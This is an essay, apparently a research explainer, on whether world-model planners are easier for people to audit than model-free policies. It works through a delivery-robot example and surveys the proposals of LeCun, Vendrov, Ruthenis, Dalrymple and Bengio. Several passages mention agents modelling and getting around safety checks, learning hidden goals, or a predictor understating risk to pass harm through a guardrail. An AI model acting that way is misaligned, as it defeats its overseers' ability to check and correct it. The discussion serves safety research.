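# Whether explicit world models make AI agents more transparent than model-free policies

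## Policies, world models and what it means to see an agent's intentions

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as the software that steers a warehouse robot or plays a video game. Some agents use a learned function, usually a neural network, to turn each observation directly into an action. Others also have a world model, which predicts what an action would lead to, so the agent can compare the likely results of several actions before taking one.

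Engineers mostly compare model-based and model-free agents by how fast they learn or how well they handle new tasks. The two designs may also differ in how well people can supervise them. If an agent predicts the consequences of its actions before acting, people could in principle inspect those predictions, see what it is about to do and why, and step in if they object. Advocates of world models count this as an advantage. Critics reply that a learned model can be as hard to interpret as any other neural network, and that planning introduces new kinds of failure.

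Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea of an internal model to Kenneth Craik, a Scottish psychologist who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives and choose the best one. Early AI researchers wrote such models by hand for toy worlds of blocks, but the models did not scale, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them. Neural networks revived the idea because they can learn a model from data. Its best-known supporters now include Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Yoshua Bengio, and Yann LeCun, who has proposed an agent architecture built around a world model.

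### Policies and world models

A policy is a function that takes what an agent observes and returns an action. It is usually written π(a|s), the probability of choosing action a in state s, where the state is whatever information the agent has about its situation. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward that measures how well it is doing. The training algorithm then shifts the policy towards actions that led to more reward. This procedure doesn't require the agent to predict the effects of its actions, and an agent that learns to act well without a separate component for making such predictions is called model-free.

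Many model-free agents pair the policy, called the "actor", with a second network, the "critic", which estimates how much reward the agent can expect from the current state onwards. During training, if an action leads to more reward than the critic predicted, the algorithm makes that action more likely. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, works this way. After training, the agent needs only the actor to run.

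An explicit world model is a separate component that designers build into an agent to predict the next state s′ from the present state s and an action a. In its simplest form it is a function s′ = f(s, a). Real models often return a range of possible next states with probabilities, and many also predict the reward. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the narrow definition as a learned transition function and a reward predictor, and observes that the wider AI literature increasingly uses the term for general-purpose simulators of all sorts.

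The word "explicit" matters because a network can learn about the world without having a separate part that makes predictions. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) distinguishes explicit from implicit world models by whether one can query the model directly. An explicit model takes a state and an action and returns a prediction, while an implicit one is predictive structure spread through a network's internal representations, with no standalone function to call.

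The attraction of an explicit world model is that its designers determine where it is, so there is "no mystery involved", as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) write in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*. But by their definition, a network contains a world model only if some simple function maps its internal activity onto a simplified picture of the world. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose control network holds the robot's position on a floor plan. They add that a network built as a world model need not pass this test. Engineers can therefore know which component predicts what happens at the next wall without knowing how its numbers represent a wall.

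### How planning works

A rollout is a chain of predicted states, produced by applying f to the present state and a first action, then to the resulting state and a second action, and so on for as many steps as needed. Oh reserves "trajectory" for a sequence of events in the real environment. The distinction is useful because a rollout is a prediction, however vivid it looks.

Planning with a world model then takes five steps.

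1. An encoder network turns the current observation into a state, s₀.
2. The planner proposes a set of candidate action sequences, each n actions long.
3. The world model rolls each candidate forward into predicted states s₁, s₂, …, sₙ.
4. A cost function c scores the predicted states, and the planner adds up the scores for each candidate.
5. The agent acts on the candidate with the lowest total.

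Written as a formula, the planner looks for the actions a₁, …, aₙ that minimise

c(s₁) + c(s₂) + … + c(sₙ), where s₁ = f(s₀, a₁), s₂ = f(s₁, a₂), and so on.

The objective is the function that ranks the outcomes. Some designers write it as a reward to maximise, which changes only the sign. When a task runs longer than the rollout, as it often does, the planner can add a critic's estimate of everything beyond sₙ. The critic is a learned network, so part of the objective may be something nobody wrote down.

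*V-JEPA 2* (2025) applies this procedure to a robot arm, using a world model called V-JEPA 2-AC. Meta researchers first trained a large encoder on video, then trained a predictor on under 62 hours of recordings of a table-top arm. Given the encoded scene and a gripper movement, the predictor returns the encoded scene a moment later. An operator gives the arm a task by supplying a picture of the desired result. The planner encodes this picture and the current camera image, draws action sequences at random, and uses the predictor to roll each one forward. It scores each sequence by the distance between the final predicted encoding and the goal encoding, so every cost in the formula above except the last is zero. It keeps the best-scoring sequences, draws new ones similar to them, and repeats this several times (the cross-entropy method). In simple reaching tests, the gripper got within 4 cm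 of its target.

The arm then carries out only the first action of the winning sequence, looks again, and makes a new plan. This method, called model-predictive control, lets the agent correct its mistakes, but it also means that the agent never carries out most of any given plan as first drawn up. How closely the later planned steps match what the agent goes on to do has to be measured.

Other planners use the same method with variations. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) summarises it as rolling candidate action sequences forward and executing the one with the lowest predicted cost. *RoboJEPA* (2026) uses it for a family of models trained on several kinds of robot, again with a goal image and the cross-entropy method.

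### A delivery robot with two routes

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel across a building and can go straight down a corridor or take a detour. Its designers have given it this objective:

score = seconds + 1000 × predicted probability of a collision

The world model predicts what would happen on each of the two routes, and the planner scores them, with lower scores being better. The factor of 1000 reflects a judgement that a guaranteed collision would be as bad as a delay of 1000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes.

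| Route | Predicted time | Predicted collision probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 30 s | 0.02 | 30 + 20 = 50 |
| Detour | 45 s | 0.001 | 45 + 1 = 46 |

The robot takes the detour. Someone reading the table can see that it does so to avoid a collision, even though the detour takes 15 seconds longer, and can work out what would have changed the decision. The robot would have taken the corridor if the model had put the risk there below 0.016, or if the designers had set the weight on collisions below about 789, the value at which the corridor's extra risk counts the same as a 15-second delay. An engineer who thinks that 0.02 is far too low for a corridor full of schoolchildren can see which number to challenge.

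A model-free policy trained on the same objective, with the score as a penalty, may do the same job just as well. It outputs "detour, 0.9", meaning that it assigns the detour a probability of 0.9. That figure is not the probability of a safe delivery, and the output doesn't include the time, the risk or a reason for the choice. A critic network would add a little information. A perfectly accurate critic would estimate the expected score at 46.4 (0.9 × 46 + 0.1 × 50), without showing how much of that is delay and how much is danger.

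The example favors the planner in some respects. The model predicts two quantities that have names and units, the objective fits on one line, there are only two candidate routes, and the robot has plenty of time. The example also assumes that the planner proposed every route worth considering. If the planner had never proposed a third route with a score of 41, the table would omit it and look just as complete.

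### Planning at the moment of choice and planning in training

A world model can be used when an agent chooses an action or only during training. In decision-time planning, the agent compares the predicted outcomes of candidate actions before choosing one, as the delivery robot does. In background planning, a policy learns from the model's rollouts during training and then acts without comparing predicted outcomes.

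MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, plans before each move by running a tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations and mostly extends the branches that have looked best so far. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), MuZero simulated 800 continuations per move in the board games and 50 in Atari video games. The more often the search visits a move, the more likely MuZero is to play it.

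DreamerV3 also has a world model, but uses it to train its policy rather than to plan its actions. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) report in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* that a single configuration outperformed specialised methods on more than 150 tasks. DreamerV3's actor and critic learn entirely from short rollouts inside the model. In the real environment, the agent samples actions from the actor "without lookahead planning". It still uses the model's encoder and memory to infer its current state, but it does not simulate future steps. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, classes the whole Dreamer family as background planning, and notes that Dreamer grew out of PlaNet, an earlier system that did plan at decision time. We therefore can't tell from the presence of a world model alone whether its predictions had any part in choosing a particular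 action.

Designers choose between these uses mainly on speed and performance. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared them for tasks that call for fast responses. They found that classical versions of decision-time planning did worse than background planning, but modern versions could match or beat it, including when the agent had to transfer what it had learned to a new setting. They did not compare transparency.

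The boundary between model-based and model-free agents is also blurring. *LeWAM* (2026) presents a single model that can act directly through its policy or, if the operator prefers, use its learned dynamics to evaluate actions the policy proposes. MuZero comes close to this. In Atari games it still played well when Schrittwieser and colleagues cut the search to one simulation, which amounts to picking moves from the policy network alone. They suggest that by the end of training the network had absorbed the benefits of search. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adopts a definition of decision-time planning that drops the usual requirement of an explicit world model, so a model-free agent could count as planning.

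### What the model predicts

World models also differ in what they predict. The delivery robot's model predicts named quantities, in seconds and probabilities. Most current models instead predict latent states, which are lists of numbers that a network uses to encode a situation, with no meaning assigned in advance to any single number.

Some latent models include a decoder, a network that turns a latent state back into something a person can look at. DreamerV3 has one, and it can predict 45 further frames of video from five images of a maze or a four-legged robot and the full sequence of actions. Its designers added the decoder to make the latent states informative, and letting people inspect them is a by-product. Oh treats the decoder as optional, since a latent state used only for planning need not contain enough detail to redraw the scene.

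MuZero's model predicts the reward, the value of a position (in a board game, roughly who will win) and the likely next move, all of which a player could understand. It computes them from an internal state that, according to Schrittwieser and colleagues, has "no semantics of environment state attached to it" and can take whatever form makes the predictions accurate. In Go, then, one can see that MuZero rates a line of play highly but cannot read the resulting board position from that state.

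World models such as V-JEPA 2-AC are joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict an encoding of a future scene rather than its pixels. In V-JEPA 2-AC, each predicted scene is a block of 16 × 16 × 1408 numbers, about 360,000 in total. Each action is only seven numbers, which give the change in the gripper's position (three numbers), orientation (three) and opening (one). An observer could therefore follow the arm's planned path without being able to see directly what the model predicts will happen to a cup in its way.

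| Agent | When it plans with a model | What the model predicts | What exists to inspect before an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain actor-critic (such as PPO) | Never; it has no model | Nothing | Action probabilities, and the critic's estimate |
| DreamerV3 | In training only | Latent states and rewards; images, through a decoder | Action probabilities; a rollout would be an extra, with no part in the choice |
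| MuZero | At every move | Rewards, values and likely moves; latent states with no set meaning | A tree of moves, with visit counts and values |
| JEPA-based planners (V-JEPA 2-AC, RoboJEPA) | At every step | Latent features of the scene | The winning action sequence and its predicted distance from the goal |

### Four questions hidden in "transparent"

People who call an agent transparent may mean quite different properties, and an agent can have one without the others. We can distinguish these properties by asking four questions.

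A plan or prediction is readable if a person can correctly state what it contains, so a blurred image that a viewer confidently misinterprets is not readable. The delivery robot's "45 seconds, 0.001" easily meets this standard, but a block of 360,000 numbers does not unless someone builds a tool that translates it correctly.

A displayed plan is faithful if it produces the action. Suppose the delivery robot's software also contained an old rule that kept it out of the corridor during office hours. The table of scores would still be readable, and the robot would still take the detour, but the scores would not be the reason. DreamerV3 has the same problem even without such a rule. An engineer could roll its model forward and decode the result into a video of the actor's predicted behavior. The video might be an excellent forecast, but the actor would have picked the same action without it.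 A JEPA planner's search, by contrast, does select the action, but it does so by comparing states that nobody can read.

A person may know the formula for a planner's objective and still be wrong about what it rewards. The delivery robot's objective is a line of arithmetic. V-JEPA 2-AC's objective looks almost as simple. It is closeness to a goal picture, and for picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, the experimenters also supplied pictures of the intermediate stages. But closeness is measured as a distance between latent states. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost and colleagues, 2026) shows that latent states can contain task-relevant information that is easy to extract but hardly affects this distance. The planner can then rank an outcome as near the goal when it is not near in any sense the operator cares about. The designers of a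 model-free policy know the reward they trained it on, but the policy does not compute that reward when it acts, and it may have learned to pursue something else that happened to earn reward in training.

Whether a reviewer can catch a bad plan in time depends as much on the setting as on the agent. The delivery robot commits to a route of half a minute or more, and its operators could easily make it wait for approval. An arm that runs on V-JEPA 2-AC plans again after every movement of at most about 13 cm. The experimenters allotted 18 such steps to moving one object, so a reviewer would have to check 18 plans. Planners of this type are currently slow. *Manufacturing Differential Sparsity* (2026) puts one planning step at up to tens of seconds, even on high-end hardware, and proposes ways to shorten it because a useful robot cannot wait that long. The delay does not help a reviewer, since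 the plan is not settled until the search ends. Once planners are fast enough for real work, a person will have to either check only a few of the plans or leave the checking to software that can interpret them.

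## The case that planning makes an agent's intentions auditable

Much of the hope that people could audit an agent by reading its plans goes back to an architecture that LeCun (2022) proposed for other purposes. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he asks how machines could learn as efficiently as people, given that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. He calls it a position paper and says that others had already formulated almost all of its ideas. His contribution is to combine them into one agent with a world model at its centre, a design he now develops at AMI Labs.

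### LeCun's objective-driven agent

In LeCun's design, a perception module estimates the current state of the world. An actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the states that would follow, and a cost module scores those states with a single number. LeCun calls this number energy and treats it as a measure of the agent's discomfort. The actor then revises the sequence to lower it. A memory stores states with their costs, and a module called the configurator adjusts the other modules for the task.

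As LeCun acknowledges, this is model-predictive control with a learned model and a partly learned cost. Because every module is differentiable, the agent can calculate how a small change in any action would change the total cost, and adjust the plan to reduce it. V-JEPA 2-AC instead draws action sequences at random and keeps the best.

The cost module has two parts. Designers fix the intrinsic cost, and training never changes it. It contains the agent's basic drives, and LeCun's examples include high costs for overloaded joints, low power reserves, extreme heat nearby and the handling of dangerous tools. The critic predicts how much intrinsic cost lies ahead. To train it, the agent stores each state with its time and intrinsic cost, looks up a past state, and adjusts the critic to predict the cost that came later. Both parts are weighted sums:

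C(s) = [u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + …] + [v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + …]

The IC terms are intrinsic and the TC terms are trained. LeCun wants the intrinsic terms to be immutable to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". But the configurator sets the weights u and v and can change them from task to task. A fixed penalty for handling dangerous tools has no effect while its weight is zero, so an auditor would need to see the weights as well as the terms.

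In a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, divides the objective into a task cost T, which measures the distance from the goal, and guardrail costs G, which he defines as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". The planner applies the guardrails to every predicted state:

total cost = T(sₙ) + G(s₁) + G(s₂) + … + G(sₙ)

The sum over intermediate states matters because a robot that crosses a room ends up in the same place whether or not it knocks someone over on the way. T gives both plans the same score, but G can separate them if the model predicts the fall and the guardrail detects it. LeCun also lets the model produce several possible futures for one plan, so the planner can prepare for the worst of them as well as the average.

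Long tasks need a hierarchy of models. LeCun's example is a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. The upper level makes rough predictions and chooses a taxi or train, one of two airports, and an airline. Its first predicted state, being at the airport, becomes the goal for the level below, which plans how to get down to the street and hail a taxi. Guardrails apply at each level. LeCun introduces the hierarchy because detailed predictions become unreliable over long periods. It might also help reviewers, since checking a plan such as "taxi, airport, flight" is far more practical than checking thousands of muscle movements.

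LeCun gives this agent two modes, which he compares to psychologist Daniel Kahneman's fast and slow thinking. In Mode-2 the agent plans as above. In Mode-1 a policy maps the state straight to an action, without consulting the world model or the cost. Planning takes a lot of computation, and because the agent has only one world model, it can plan only one complex task at a time. Once it has planned a task often enough, it trains a policy to imitate the results, and the policy takes over the task. The agent's most practised behavior would therefore have no plan to inspect.

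### What LeCun claims and what others inferred

LeCun claims that such systems would be controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Developers make a language model safer by training it further on examples of good and bad behavior, but LeCun thinks this training cannot reliably carry over to new situations. A planner instead computes the guardrail cost of each candidate plan before choosing one, even in situations that never came up in training. In an April 2026 lecture at Brown, LeCun repeated the claim and contrasted agents that predict actions, among which he counts those built on language models, with agents that search for actions by predicting their consequences. The lecture's architecture diagrams include guardrails, but the robot results he presents are about planning. One of his examples, V-JEPA 2-AC, scores only the final state of each plan, so it has a task cost and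 no guardrails.

Software computes the guardrail costs, so none of this requires a person to read a plan. LeCun's choice of model even makes plans harder to read. He says in the same lecture that world models should predict abstract representations that leave out irrelevant and unpredictable detail, and should not be simulators, digital twins or video generators, which a person could inspect most easily. A reviewer could not read the abstract predictions without a decoder, and how well decoders work is an empirical question.

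Control still requires some knowledge of what latent states mean. For a guardrail to penalise "a person on the floor", somebody has to specify which latent states count as a person on the floor. Steven Byrnes similarly argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the design is safe only if someone solves a hard open problem concerning the intrinsic cost.

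People also expect world models other than LeCun's design to make AI easier to understand. The Quanta Magazine article lists better interpretability and more reliable reasoning among the possible benefits of "robust and verifiable" world models, but adds that nobody yet knows how to build them.

### Checking a plan for catastrophes

Soon after LeCun's paper appeared, the AI researcher Ivan Vendrov argued that interpretability would become much easier if the first transformative AI had this architecture. The agent plans explicitly, and its world model is "purely predictive" because its job is to be accurate, while the agent's drives are in the cost module. Anyone who could understand the model's hidden states could therefore see what the agent was planning to do. Operators could then check a plan for catastrophic states before letting the agent carry it out.

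The argument depends on separating an agent's predictions from its goals. A model-free policy stores what it has learned about the world and what it has learned to pursue in the same weights, and nobody knows in advance where either is. In LeCun's agent, the designers put them in separate modules. A prediction that the corridor will be crowded should therefore be only a forecast, whether the agent's objective is to avoid the crowd or join it.

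Vendrov said this requires people to first understand the hidden states, which he thought they could do with the "circuits" approach, which reverse-engineers networks by tracing which internal features drive which others. He also warned that a sufficiently powerful agent could learn to model the safety checks and get around them, though he believed the relatively transparent structure would give the defender a big advantage.

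His remaining worry is that if developers train the whole agent end to end, the world model or the configurator might start to learn implicit policies, which would undermine the interpretability he hoped for. Suppose the delivery robot's developers trained its world model on both delivery outcomes and prediction accuracy. The model might learn to output a collision probability of 0.02 for the corridor because that number leads the planner to take the detour, and detours have gone well. The table of scores would look the same, but the 0.02 would no longer be a forecast. LeCun's design allows this because he wants cost gradients to flow back through the world model and perception for learning as well as for planning. To train the world model on prediction error alone, developers would have to block those gradients when they update it.

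Vendrov did not think readable plans alone would make such agents safe. Simple drives combined with a powerful world model can produce behavior that nobody predicts from the parts, so he expected most safety-relevant properties to show up only when the modules interact. He compared the problem to self-driving cars, which need enormous amounts of testing even though engineers can understand and debug each component separately. The outcome would depend heavily on how much power the people deploying the agent gave it, how far ahead they let it plan and how carefully they checked its plans. He expected careful checking to require more resources as agents became more capable.

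### Reading the world model alone

In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023), the alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis argues for a different use of the same separation. He claims that tools for understanding and editing only the world model of an artificial general intelligence would be enough to align it robustly, even if its plans and values remained opaque.

His reason is that people care about abstract things, such as whether anyone gets hurt, while designers can usually reward only what a sensor measures. The delivery robot's designers may want it to avoid hurting people, but they can easily count only contacts with the bumper. If they could open the world model and find the variable that stands for an injured person, they could write the objective in terms of it.

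Ruthenis describes several ways to proceed from there. Developers could fine-tune the existing AI towards the right target. They could keep only the world model and train a new policy on it, which would avoid inheriting any goals the old policy had formed. With a better theory of search, they might write the planner by hand. If all this failed, they could study the model directly for knowledge that would help solve the rest of the problem.

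He thinks world models are easier to read than the rest of an AI for two reasons. The first is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that useful concepts such as "tree" reflect the structure of the world, so different learners should converge on similar ones. The second is that many parts of an agent use its world model, so the information in it has to be in a consistent format. People who worked out that format might decode the whole model at once instead of feature by feature.

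Ruthenis also reports evidence against his view. ROME, a technique for editing facts stored in a language model, can make the model write as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. Yet when someone asks the edited model about Rome, it does not mention the tower. If the network kept its facts in one organised place, the edit should also change what it writes about Rome. He suggests that either researchers have failed to find the organised model or current networks are not yet capable enough to need one. Neither explanation has much support beyond his theoretical arguments. An explicit world model would settle where the facts are, but not whether they have a consistent format.

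Ruthenis distinguishes a store of concepts, such as what a tree is, from a simulation engine that uses them to predict what would happen next. Most of his arguments for readability apply to the store. He is less certain that people could follow everything in a simulation, and this matters for auditing because a plan is a simulation. He also sees fewer reasons to expect an agent's plans to have a readable format, though he allows that they might share the world model's. So even if he is right, people might be able to edit a robot's concept of "corridor" and still struggle to follow what it expects to happen there next.

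Commenters on his post accepted different parts of the argument. One expected that people could build models with readable pointers to things like chairs, but was pessimistic about doing the same for human values. Another pointed out that a model can represent the same facts in many ways, so it might contain several rough matches for one human concept, each with a different weight.

In his 2025 *Research Agenda*, Ruthenis proposes building a world model that is readable from the start and has no agent attached. An algorithm would compress a large body of data into the shortest description it could find in a human-readable language such as Python. He expects the shortest description to be organised into concepts, because a good concept avoids repeating information. He answers the objection that powerful world models are inevitably messy by arguing that people can already interpret one, their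 own. This shows that a readable model of the world can exist, but reading one's own concepts is easier than reading somebody else's. The agenda is also far from a working system. Ruthenis describes one of its three main subproblems, slicing raw data into usable datasets, as "basically greenfield".

### A policy trained inside a model that people understand

In a comment on Ruthenis's *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, David Dalrymple (davidad) proposes a way to keep an agent without trusting what it has learned. Developers would build AI modules to help people construct an interpretable world model, then discard the modules and train a completely new policy. That policy would learn about the world only through simulations from the interpretable model, with no access to the raw data. Dalrymple considers this far more promising than fine-tuning an existing AI, which he calls "much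 more hopeless".

His earlier proposal, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, is built on the same separation between learning a world model, planning against it and acting in real time. He cites MuZero as evidence that a system divided in this way can be very capable. But he asks for much more than MuZero offers, since MuZero's internal states have no fixed meaning. He hypothesizes that developers can train a predictive model that a group of people can fully understand and that covers enough of the world to end the period of acute risk from AI.

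The proposal uses background planning, as in DreamerV3, so the new policy could act without producing a plan for anyone to inspect. People could instead audit the world model, which contains everything the policy could learn from. If the model contained no information about the operators' passwords, for example, the policy could not have learned them in training. The audit would not show how the policy uses what it has learned, so the proposal also calls for formal proofs that the policy's behavior in the model meets the stated requirements. Those proofs would apply to the real world only as far as the model is accurate.

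Dalrymple went on to direct the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. According to *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions in davidad's understanding*, he has since become more hopeful about working with existing AI systems and considers some of them sufficiently aligned already.

### Keeping the predictor and dropping the agent

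Yoshua Bengio's group takes the separation furthest by trying to build a predictor with no goals. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) trace the danger of advanced AI to implicit agency, meaning goals that a system picks up in training without its designers specifying them. They see two main sources. A system trained to imitate human writing may imitate human drives, and one trained on people's approval may learn to steer people.

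They distinguish predicting what an agent will do from being one. A historian can explain why a general lied without lying. Their proposed system, the Scientist AI, should forecast deception, planning and the effects of its own answers in the same detached way. It has three stages:

1. A program converts source texts into statements and marks who said what. If a building manager writes "the corridor is safe", the dataset records that the manager made this claim, and the truth of the claim remains something to estimate.
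2. Training fits a predictor Q to this fixed dataset. Given a question y and a context x, it returns Q(y | x), an estimate of the probability that a careful Bayesian reasoner would assign to y on the evidence.
3. Ordinary software decides what to do with the answer. Before releasing an answer or taking an action, it asks the predictor how likely harm would be, and it withholds the output if the risk is too high.

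To guard against hidden goals, Bengio and colleagues require that training never reward a prediction for what happens after someone uses it. For example, a forecast gets no reward for frightening people into a better decision. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor trained this way disinterested. They call it honest if its answers are calibrated and not strategic, though an honest predictor can still be wrong.

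The guardrail compares the risk of acting with the risk of doing nothing by using the log-odds of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm. Suppose the predictor put the chance of a collision at 0.02 if the delivery robot entered the corridor and 0.001 if it stayed put. The log-odds would be about −3.9 and −6.9. The difference of 3.0 means that entering would make the odds of a collision roughly 20 times higher. With a threshold of 2 for this difference, the software would keep the robot out of the corridor.

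This design might also produce explanations that people can read without a decoder. A second component, the Explainer, can propose relevant statements in ordinary language, which the predictor evaluates and averages over to reach a numerical answer. The system can return these statements with the answer they contributed to. The predictor can also answer directly, in which case there are no statements to show.

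Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They argue that a predictor could get serious harm past the guardrail only by underestimating risk in a coordinated way across many questions. Such predictors are a tiny fraction of all possible ones, they argue, and nothing in training pushes towards them. The proof assumes that these predictors are also rare among the networks that training would reach. Bengio and colleagues specify what the program that labels the source texts must achieve but offer no finished algorithm for it. They also leave out misuse and harm from honest mistakes, and they note that developers can still make a disinterested predictor part of an agent.

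Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, agrees that a world model should be able to block a neural network's actions but thinks that the model itself must not be a neural network. He imagines a calculator that looks up its answers in a huge table of unknown origin. It might pass 120 tests and fail the next, because passing them doesn't confirm any general theory of how it multiplies. He argues that large neural networks have the same problem and that only symbolic or conventionally engineered software could make a trustworthy guardrail. His argument is too sweeping, since engineers have formally verified some properties of small networks, but it does apply to networks with billions of weights, for which such proofs are infeasible. He adds that the guardrail must model people and institutions as well as physics, because much of the harm AI can do is social. No existing symbolic model of society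 could do this.

### What a reviewer should be able to do

These proposals differ, but together they imply that a reviewer should be able to do four things with an agent that plans. The delivery robot example illustrates each one.

The reviewer could read the prediction before the robot moves and dispute any number that looks wrong. Vendrov wanted the hidden states to allow this, and it is easy here because the model predicts named quantities.

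The reviewer, or a program acting on their behalf, could veto a plan. If the operators forbid any route with a predicted collision probability above 0.01, that limit rules out the corridor however much time it saves. LeCun instead adds his guardrails to the planner's total as costs, which a large enough benefit elsewhere can always outweigh. He also describes guardrails as constraints, so an auditor would need to know which of the two the software implements.

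The reviewer could also use the model to score alternative plans. Sending the robot down the corridor at half speed might take 60 seconds and cut the predicted risk to 0.004. That plan would score 60 + 4 = 64, so the detour, at 46, would still be better. The model can score this option even if the planner never did, as long as it makes good predictions for unusual actions. A reviewer can also test how a model-free policy's choice would change in a different situation, but the policy doesn't predict what would happen there.

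Finally, the operators could change the objective without retraining the model. If they decided the robot was too cautious and halved the collision weight to 500, the predictions would stay the same and only the arithmetic would change.

| Route | Predicted time | Predicted collision probability | Score at weight 1000 | Score at weight 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 30 s | 0.02 | 50 | 40 |
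| Detour | 45 s | 0.001 | 46 | 45.5 |

The robot now takes the corridor, and anyone can see that the new weight caused the switch. If the operators had also kept their limit of 0.01, the robot would still take the detour.

A model-free policy trained with a collision weight of 1000 contains no such number to edit. Its designers would have to retrain it, unless they had originally trained it on varied weights and given it the weight as an input. Planners that use a critic have a milder version of this problem, because a critic trained at the old weight would still count each future collision as 1000 after the operators changed the formula. Training separate critics for delay and collisions, as LeCun's weighted sum allows, would help, but their estimates would still be based on how the robot behaved during training.

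V-JEPA 2-AC already offers a simple form of this flexibility, since its operator can change the task by changing the goal image, without further training.

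## The case that it does not, and the case that architecture is the wrong comparison

Reviewers could read, veto and dispute the delivery robot's plans because its world model makes predictions in seconds and probabilities. Critics of the transparency argument focus on agents whose models predict latent states, and doubt that knowing which component produced those states helps a reviewer much.

### What the label on a component is worth

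Commenters on Vendrov's *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* disputed his argument. One objected that LeCun's agent would still be "a big old pile of vectors" with a cost function on top, and that people might not understand the cost function either, since it scores states in the model's own terms. The commenter thought the model might learn concepts that people could identify by tracing its circuits, but that this was equally true of any current neural network. If so, circuit tracing is no reason to prefer an agent with a world model.

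In another comment, a reader doubted that guardrails could reliably identify people in the model's predictions, because people are complicated and the world model is "potentially a shifting inscrutable mess".

The word "shifting" adds a problem that decoding the model once would not solve. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost never to change, while the world model goes on learning. Suppose a tiny model describes the delivery robot's situation with two numbers, crowding first and battery charge second, and a fixed guardrail penalises a high first number. After more training, the model might hold the same two numbers in the opposite order. Its forecasts would be just as good, because prediction error doesn't depend on which number comes first, but the guardrail would now penalise a full battery. The same goes for any reversible transformation R of the latent states. If the encoder outputs z = Rs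 instead of s, the model

f′(z, a) = R f(R⁻¹z, a)

makes the same forecasts as f. A real network is unlikely to swap two numbers overnight, but its states can drift gradually.

Byrnes raised this puzzle in the discussion under his reply to LeCun. Roman Leventov, who also writes about AI alignment, answered that "fixed" is a matter of degree. Developers could slow the world model's learning enough for guardrails, interpretability tools and human understanding to keep pace. He thought the upper levels of the model might have to stay nearly unchanged for five years at a time. That would make the guardrails more dependable, but the agent could hardly revise its general picture of the world.

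Vendrov's commenters also disagreed about whether dividing an agent into modules makes it easier to interpret. If developers train the modules separately, people can infer something about each one from its training. But a module might also become an optimiser with its own goal (a mesa-optimiser). One commenter expected a world model to remain just that, because developers can tailor its structure and training narrowly to prediction. Another argued that training would be unlikely to produce a second optimiser inside a system that already has one, and a third replied that every module can do its job better by optimising something. None of them had evidence from a trained agent of this kind.

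One commenter thought interpretability would be extraordinarily hard with LeCun's design, and "even worse in other approaches". A reply defending Vendrov argued that a planner might still be easier to read than a policy, because its actions have a clear causal explanation, which is that the agent predicted a particular low-cost state. People may struggle to decode that state, but the reply's author thought this much easier than working out a policy's goal from its activations. The reply assumes that the division between model and actor survives training, as Vendrov also required.

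For V-JEPA 2-AC, however, that state is a block of 360,000 numbers. The explanation might help an engineer find a bug, but a reviewer would learn little from it about the consequences of the arm's movement.

### A component called a world model may not contain one

Li and colleagues' definition makes the opacity objection precise. In their robot vacuum example, W is the real living room and a camera α turns it into an image in X. The first part of the control network, f₁, turns the image into internal activity in Z, and the rest, f₂, turns that activity into motor commands. M is the robot's position on a floor plan. The network contains M as a world model if there are two simple functions, φ from the room to the floor plan and g from the network's activity to the floor plan, such that

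φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))) for every state w of the room.

An observer can find the robot on the floor plan either by looking at the room or by reading the network, and both methods give the same position.

Both functions have to be simple. If g could be any function, anything computed from the activity would count as a model. A very complicated g might also compute the robot's location itself, in which case its success would reveal little about the network. In practice g is often a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations. For φ, Li and colleagues suggest functions that a person can understand, such as a human labeller's judgement.

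Li and colleagues say that explicit world models need not pass this test, citing the ones David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2018 and Genie, which generates interactive environments. Accurate prediction is not enough to pass. A program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, and they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game.

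Their definition covers only how a network represents states. They leave the effects of actions to future work, so a network can meet the definition without predicting anything. That is not enough for reviewing a planner, because a probe that finds a cup in the encoding of a camera image must also find it in the states the model predicts three or ten steps ahead, and those may differ from encodings of real images.

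Li and colleagues add further conditions, two of which bear directly on auditing. The first is that a world model should be causal. Suppose the activity Z has two parts, Z₁ and Z₂, and a probe reads the floor plan from Z₁ while f₂ uses only Z₂. The probe's reading would be correct, but Z₁ would have no effect on where the robot goes. To rule this out, researchers change the representation and check whether the output changes. Li and colleagues give the example of a network that OpenAI researchers trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether a review was positive. The network wrote negative text when the researchers held that neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one.

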